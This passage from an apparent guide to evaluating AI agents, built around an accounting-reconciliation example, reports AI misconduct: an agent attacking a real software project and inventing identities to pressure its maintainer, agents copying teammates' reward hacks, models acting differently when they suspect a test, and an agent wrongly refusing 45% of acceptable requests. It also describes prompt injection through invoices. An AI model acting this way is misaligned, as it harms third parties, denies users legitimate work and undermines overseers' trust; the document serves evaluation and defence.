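The best evidence would come from comparing the harm caused by many products whose user tests before release varied in quality. Health records come fairly close, because American vendors had to report usability tests to get their products certified. Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards* covers Raj Ratwani and colleagues' analysis of these reports. Of the vendors analyzed, 63% tested fewer than the recommended 15 users, 17% included no physicians in tests of systems meant for physicians, and another 12% gave too little detail to tell whether physicians took part.

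Ratwani suggested that such lapses may be a major reason for the products' poor usability. The analysis shows that many tests were weak, but it didn't compare harm from well-tested and badly tested products. A later scheme for scoring vendors' tests doesn't fill this gap. Ratwani explained in a statement from the American Medical Association that the scheme rates how well vendors follow good testing practice, not how usable their products are.

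Certified products can have dangerous faults. *Improving the Usability and Safety of Digital Health Systems* cites a finding that 3.7% of the products in one survey had failed to meet a certification requirement in a way that might harm patients. To learn whether usability testing helped, someone would have to compare the tests of those products with the tests of the other 96.3%.

Two other studies support parts of the argument. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* found that hospitals whose staff rated their record systems more highly also did better on a standard safety test of those systems. But the ratings came from staff already using the systems, and the study didn't examine injuries from drugs. The Swiss paper also describes a redesign, based on users' needs, of the screens for ordering children's blood products. Ordering errors fell significantly, including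 transfusions given too fast, but safety outcomes didn't change during the study. Serious harm may have been too rare to show a difference, or other staff may already have been catching the errors.

There is little evidence that moderated studies predict later harm, even for medical devices, the field with the most experience of them. Published studies that compare a product's validation results with its later incident reports are hard to find, and the comparison would be difficult to do well. Manufacturers normally fix the serious problems they find in validation, so a poor first result may lead to a safer product. Incident reports also omit harm that nobody noticed or reported.

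The evidence for agents is more limited. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert evaluations. Researchers less consistently examined whether the results held elsewhere or how the agents affected clinical work.

Williams and colleagues did compare forecasts with what happened after release, though without user sessions. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. After release, they applied the same measurements to real use. Among kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts cover only forbidden content,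 such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehavior, the tests were right 54% of the time and the new method 92%.

Predicting the size of a rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The worst forecast was for using the browser as a calculator, which the researchers expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases but found in 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real product. Such differences could easily be larger for an agent that works inside a company's accounting system. The method also can't find very rare failures, because a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

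A finance developer could make and check forecasts in the same way. Before releasing the reconciliation agent, it could write down how many false matches it expects per 100,000 lines and what share of them accountants will miss. Some months later, with customers' permission, outside accountants could check a random sample of live ledgers against the source documents. They should use the same definition of a serious error as the original study, or the developer won't know whether the agent's performance or the way of counting has changed.

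## Safety failures these studies do not reach, and the tests that do

An agent can reconcile accounts accurately and still be unsafe. It might obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice, or help a dishonest bookkeeper cover up a theft. Moderated studies provide evidence about safety that tests of the model alone can't, but they rarely expose failures like these.

### The case for user studies as safety evidence

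The harm an error does depends on who receives it and what they do next. An accountant who rejects a false match loses a minute, but if nobody at her company opens the invoices, the same match may lead the company to cut off a customer who has paid. A test of the model alone would score the two cases the same.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, build a framework on this argument. It has three layers:

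- **Capability:** what the AI system does by itself, such as how often it states something false
- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use it, such as whether they believe the false statement
- **Systemic impact:** what it does to organizations, the economy and society.

The reasoning comes from safety engineering, where engineers used to check a system's parts one at a time and treat the combined results as proof of safety. That method works badly when people and software can interact in many different ways. Weidinger and colleagues therefore call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". They surveyed existing safety evaluations in October 2023 and found that few covered the other two layers.

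OpenAI's tests of Operator, its early web-browsing agent, show what a developer can miss without the second layer. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the agent made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks, five of them irreversible or possibly severe, such as emailing the wrong person. OpenAI then trained it to ask the user before taking consequential steps, and estimated that such safeguards cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test, the agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

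But asking prevents a mistake only if the user notices the mistake. If users noticed 45% of mistakes, as the accountants did in the invented study, an agent that asked 92% of the time would prevent only about 41% of them (0.92 × 0.45). Without participants, OpenAI could measure how often the agent asked but not how often users noticed the mistakes.

More recent work compares tests with and without people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which five organizations submitted seven AI applications. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of them. Higher scores mean more risk, and the maximum is 10.

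| Application's task | Scripted prompts | People trying to break it | People using it normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Discussing a TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Scripted prompts made the first two applications look safer than they did when people used them, and made the third look riskier. A developer with only the scripted results couldn't have known which way they were wrong. The scores are rough because the meal planner got only eight scripted prompts and the scores from human testing partly reflect the testers' opinions. The tasks were also much simpler than reconciling accounts.

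### The case against

Participants in a moderated study do ordinary work with their employers' permission while a researcher watches. None of them is trying to steal from the company, and their suppliers' invoices are probably genuine. For safety, the agent works on a copied ledger and can't pay anyone, which also removes opportunities for harm. Each session lasts two hours and involves one agent.

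Weidinger and colleagues' framework also supports this objection, because they consider the human interaction layer insufficient as well. The objection means that a developer can't cite 16 uneventful sessions as evidence that the agent resists fraud, but it doesn't weaken the study's evidence about how often accountants miss a false match.

OpenAI grouped Operator's risks by whether they came from a user with a harmful request, a mistake by the model, or a hostile website. A moderated study mainly examines the model's mistakes, so the developer needs other tests for hostile material and dishonest users.

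### Hostile instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by placing instructions for the agent inside a document or web page. For example, a fraudulent supplier could send an invoice containing an instruction to change the supplier's bank details.

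Adding more ledgers of the ordinary kind won't show how the agent responds to an invoice written by an attacker. Attackers choose their wording to make the agent fail, and try something else when it doesn't, so the failure rate on honest invoices is little help in predicting how often attacks will succeed.

The right test is red teaming, in which security specialists write hostile invoices, payment notes and emails and keep revising them. The team should judge the results by the agent's tool calls, since the agent's report might not mention a change to bank details.

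A fixed set of synthetic attacks can be too easy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent ignored planted instructions in 99.5% of synthetic examples, but in 95% of cases based on red teamers' findings. It resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it elsewhere, compared with 75% for an earlier agent. The first test used a different browser from the others, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and current agents may do much better. Still, developers should repeat the red teaming for each new model, because a newer model can be worse at resisting a particular attack.

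Red teamers also have to limit their attacks when an agent can affect real people. OpenAI advised Operator's outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause harm, and some built mock websites instead. The company acknowledged that the testers' findings might not capture the worst real-world risks. A finance developer can give its red team a copied ledger and a simulated bank so that each attack can run to completion.

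The developer can then combine the two methods. If an attack makes the agent propose a fraudulent payment, the developer can add that proposal to the synthetic file and see whether accountants approve it.

### Deliberate misuse

People who intend to embezzle are unlikely to volunteer for a moderated study, and even less likely to attempt it during a session, so misuse evaluations have testers play the dishonest user. Testers might ask the agent to disguise a payment to a relative as a supplier's bill, then measure whether it helps and whether its help makes the fraud easier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has developed a way to measure how AI models could assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

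The evaluation should include acceptable requests, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. Operator refused 97% of a set of requests for illicit help. But on a test that included acceptable requests, it wrongly refused 45% of them, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

In finance, the same request can be honest or dishonest depending on who makes it. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent refused to make account transfers. That was sensible for a consumer product, but a company treasurer makes transfers every day. The evaluation should pair each dishonest request with a similar one from someone authorized to make it. Bloomberg's tests of general filters suggest that people who know finance should help write these requests.

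### Harmful conduct by the agent itself

An agent can also do harm that neither its user nor an attacker asked for. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

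The test was very different from a reconciliation. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty task description made it appear that no permitted solution existed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such conduct is elsewhere, so the incident doesn't show that an accounting agent would do anything similar. But if an accounting agent did have this problem, an ordinary session would be unlikely to reveal it, because most reconciliations have an honest solution and the agent has few permissions.

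AISI (2026) then investigated the model's behavior in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the events in simulation. Mythos 5 often went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test didn't lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express (*UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

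A developer therefore can't rely on asking an agent what it would do, or assume that one model will behave like another. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs in Anthropic's own replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. AISI did find similar problems in models from other companies, though.

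An alignment evaluation gives an agent an opportunity to misbehave and records whether the agent does. AISI considers this much harder than testing what a model can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents the institute's methods. For a reconciliation agent, the developer could create a ledger with a difference that no document explains, and give the agent permission to post an entry that would remove it. A safe agent would report the difference without posting the entry. The developer should repeat the test many times with different amounts, deadlines and permissions.

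The main difficulty is that the agent may treat the test as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even then, partly because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. Good behavior is harder to interpret, since an agent that recognizes a test might act differently in real use. Anthropic's analysis of other incidents involving its models also discusses how hard it is to build evaluations that predict real behavior. The developer should therefore limit the agent's permissions even if it passes the test.

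### Interaction among agents

A company may run a reconciliation agent alongside others that handle invoices and expenses, and each may read the others' work. An agent that follows the rules when it runs alone may break them when it works with other agents.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and 4% among those who saw only honest work.

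Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw these cheats in the shared record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings.

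All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Readers therefore can't use the percentages to predict how accounting agents will behave, but they are a good reason to test agents together.

In accounting, a reconciliation agent might learn how a company works by reading the previous month's approved matches. If an accountant approved a false match in March, the agent might treat it as permission to make similar matches in April. To test this, a developer could run the agents together on a copy of a company's records, once with an approved false match in the shared history and once with a clean history, and compare the results. Vaid likewise recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded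 work.

The developer should also check that agents meant to work separately can't share material. In AISI's July test, later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left on a public website.

### Loss of vigilance and skill

Accountants may check less carefully after seeing thousands of correct matches, and junior colleagues who have never reconciled accounts by hand may not learn what a false match looks like. A two-hour session is too short for either change to happen. Weidinger and colleagues note that some effects of AI systems appear only over time, so researchers have to follow the same people for longer.

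A study could follow accountants for a year. Each month, they would review a batch containing a few planted errors, and every few months they would reconcile a small ledger without the agent. The researchers would need a comparison group that still works by hand, because a busy season could also lower the detection rate. Participants would agree at the start to occasional errors planted in copied batches, but would not know when to expect them.

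The study should include whole departments where possible. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may trust a system more when everyone they work with uses it, and a study of isolated volunteers would miss this. The researchers should also keep in touch with people who stop using the agent. If the most careful accountants stop, the detection rate among those who remain will fall even though nobody has become less careful.

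Few developers will delay a release for a year to run this study. They can start it with the first customers, but until it ends they shouldn't claim that accountants will stay alert.

### Harm to people outside the session

The accountant and her employer agree to the study, but the customers and suppliers in the ledger don't take part. If the agent matches a customer's payment to someone else's invoice, that customer may get threatening letters about a debt that doesn't exist. The accountant may never hear about the letters if another department sends them. The software maintainer in AISI's incident also had no part in the test.

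An impact assessment starts by listing the people the agent's decisions could affect and asking some of them how an error would harm them. A payment that arrives three weeks late may seem minor to the accountant but leave a small supplier unable to pay wages. The team should also find out how an affected person would discover a mistake and get it corrected.

Next, the team compares error rates between groups. For example, banks may spell a customer's name in several ways if it was originally written in another alphabet, and an agent that compares names might miss more of that customer's payments. The overall error rate could be low even if most of the errors fell on a few customers. Sixteen ledgers may contain too few such names for the team to detect this, so it may need to create more examples.

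Some harm is visible only at a large scale. An agent that pays suppliers a day late on average would hardly matter to one company, but could matter to suppliers if thousands of their customers used it. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know about such effects until after release, and suggest using forecasts and experience with comparable technology in the meantime.

### Rare and changing errors

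A small study is unlikely to reveal an error that affects one company in a thousand, and it can't reveal one that a future update will introduce. Shadow running can find some of the rare errors before release. In a shadow run, the agent reconciles live accounts while the accountants do their usual work. The agent's output has no effect, and the accountants don't see it. Reviewers then compare the two results.

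Shadow running covers far more companies than moderated sessions can, including their year-end adjustments and unusual transactions. As with the answer keys, reviewers should also check a sample of the matches on which the agent and the accountant agree. Shadow running can't measure over-reliance, because nobody relies on the agent's output.

In a staged release, the developer gives the agent more users and permissions step by step. An accounting agent could begin by writing reports for a few companies, later propose entries, and finally post the entries that accountants approve. The developer should decide beforehand when to move the agent back a stage. OpenAI first released Operator to a limited group so it could watch real use closely.

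Audits of live work and retests of new models should continue after the full release. For serious actions, the developer also needs controls that work immediately. AISI discovered its July incident through general security monitoring after the agents had acted, and is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. A finance company should likewise stop a suspicious payment before it leaves the bank, because the money may be impossible to recover.

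### How official programs combine tests

NIST's ARIA program tests the same application in three ways. According to the program's design document, model testing checks whether the application can do what its developer claims, red teaming tries to make it fail, and field testing examines its effects in regular use. In each of the three published examples, the overall risk score is the highest of the three test scores. The meal planner, for instance, scored 6.30 overall because of its scripted test, even though it did better with people. A finance developer could adopt the same rule so that a good result with accountants couldn't offset a bad one from red teaming.

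The pilot also shows that results are hard to judge without an answer key. In 111 of 964 judgments, NIST's reviewers couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules.

NIST published the results of its ARIA pilot in November 2025 and plans to improve how it measures uncertainty. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification program, so a developer can't cite a score as official approval. In later rounds, industries will be able to adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

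The AI Live Testing program at the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, supports firms as they test AI systems in real markets. These tests are closer to daily work than ARIA's tasks about meal plans and holidays, but taking part doesn't prove that a system is safe.

### Matching claims to evidence

A developer should state each safety claim separately, because evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

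| Safety claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants catch the agent's serious errors | Detection and correction rates for planted errors in a silent review | High satisfaction scores |
| The agent rarely makes serious errors | Checked results from many new companies, followed by audits of live work | No serious errors in 16 ledgers |
| The agent resists hostile documents | Red teaming with new attacks, judged by the agent's tool calls | A high score on a fixed set of artificial attacks |
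| The agent doesn't help with fraud | A misuse evaluation that includes similar honest requests | A high refusal rate |
| The agent stays within its limits when it can't finish a task honestly | Repeated alignment evaluations, plus tests of the controls on its permissions | The agent's own account of what it would do |
| The agent remains safe alongside other agents | Multi-agent tests with a bad shortcut in the shared record | Separate tests of each agent |
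| Accountants stay alert and keep their skills | A long study with planted errors and a comparison group | One session with new users |
| The agent doesn't harm customers or suppliers | An impact assessment that includes them and compares error rates between groups | Approval from the accountant's employer |
| The agent remains safe after release | Shadow running before release, then a staged release with continued monitoring | Results from an earlier model |
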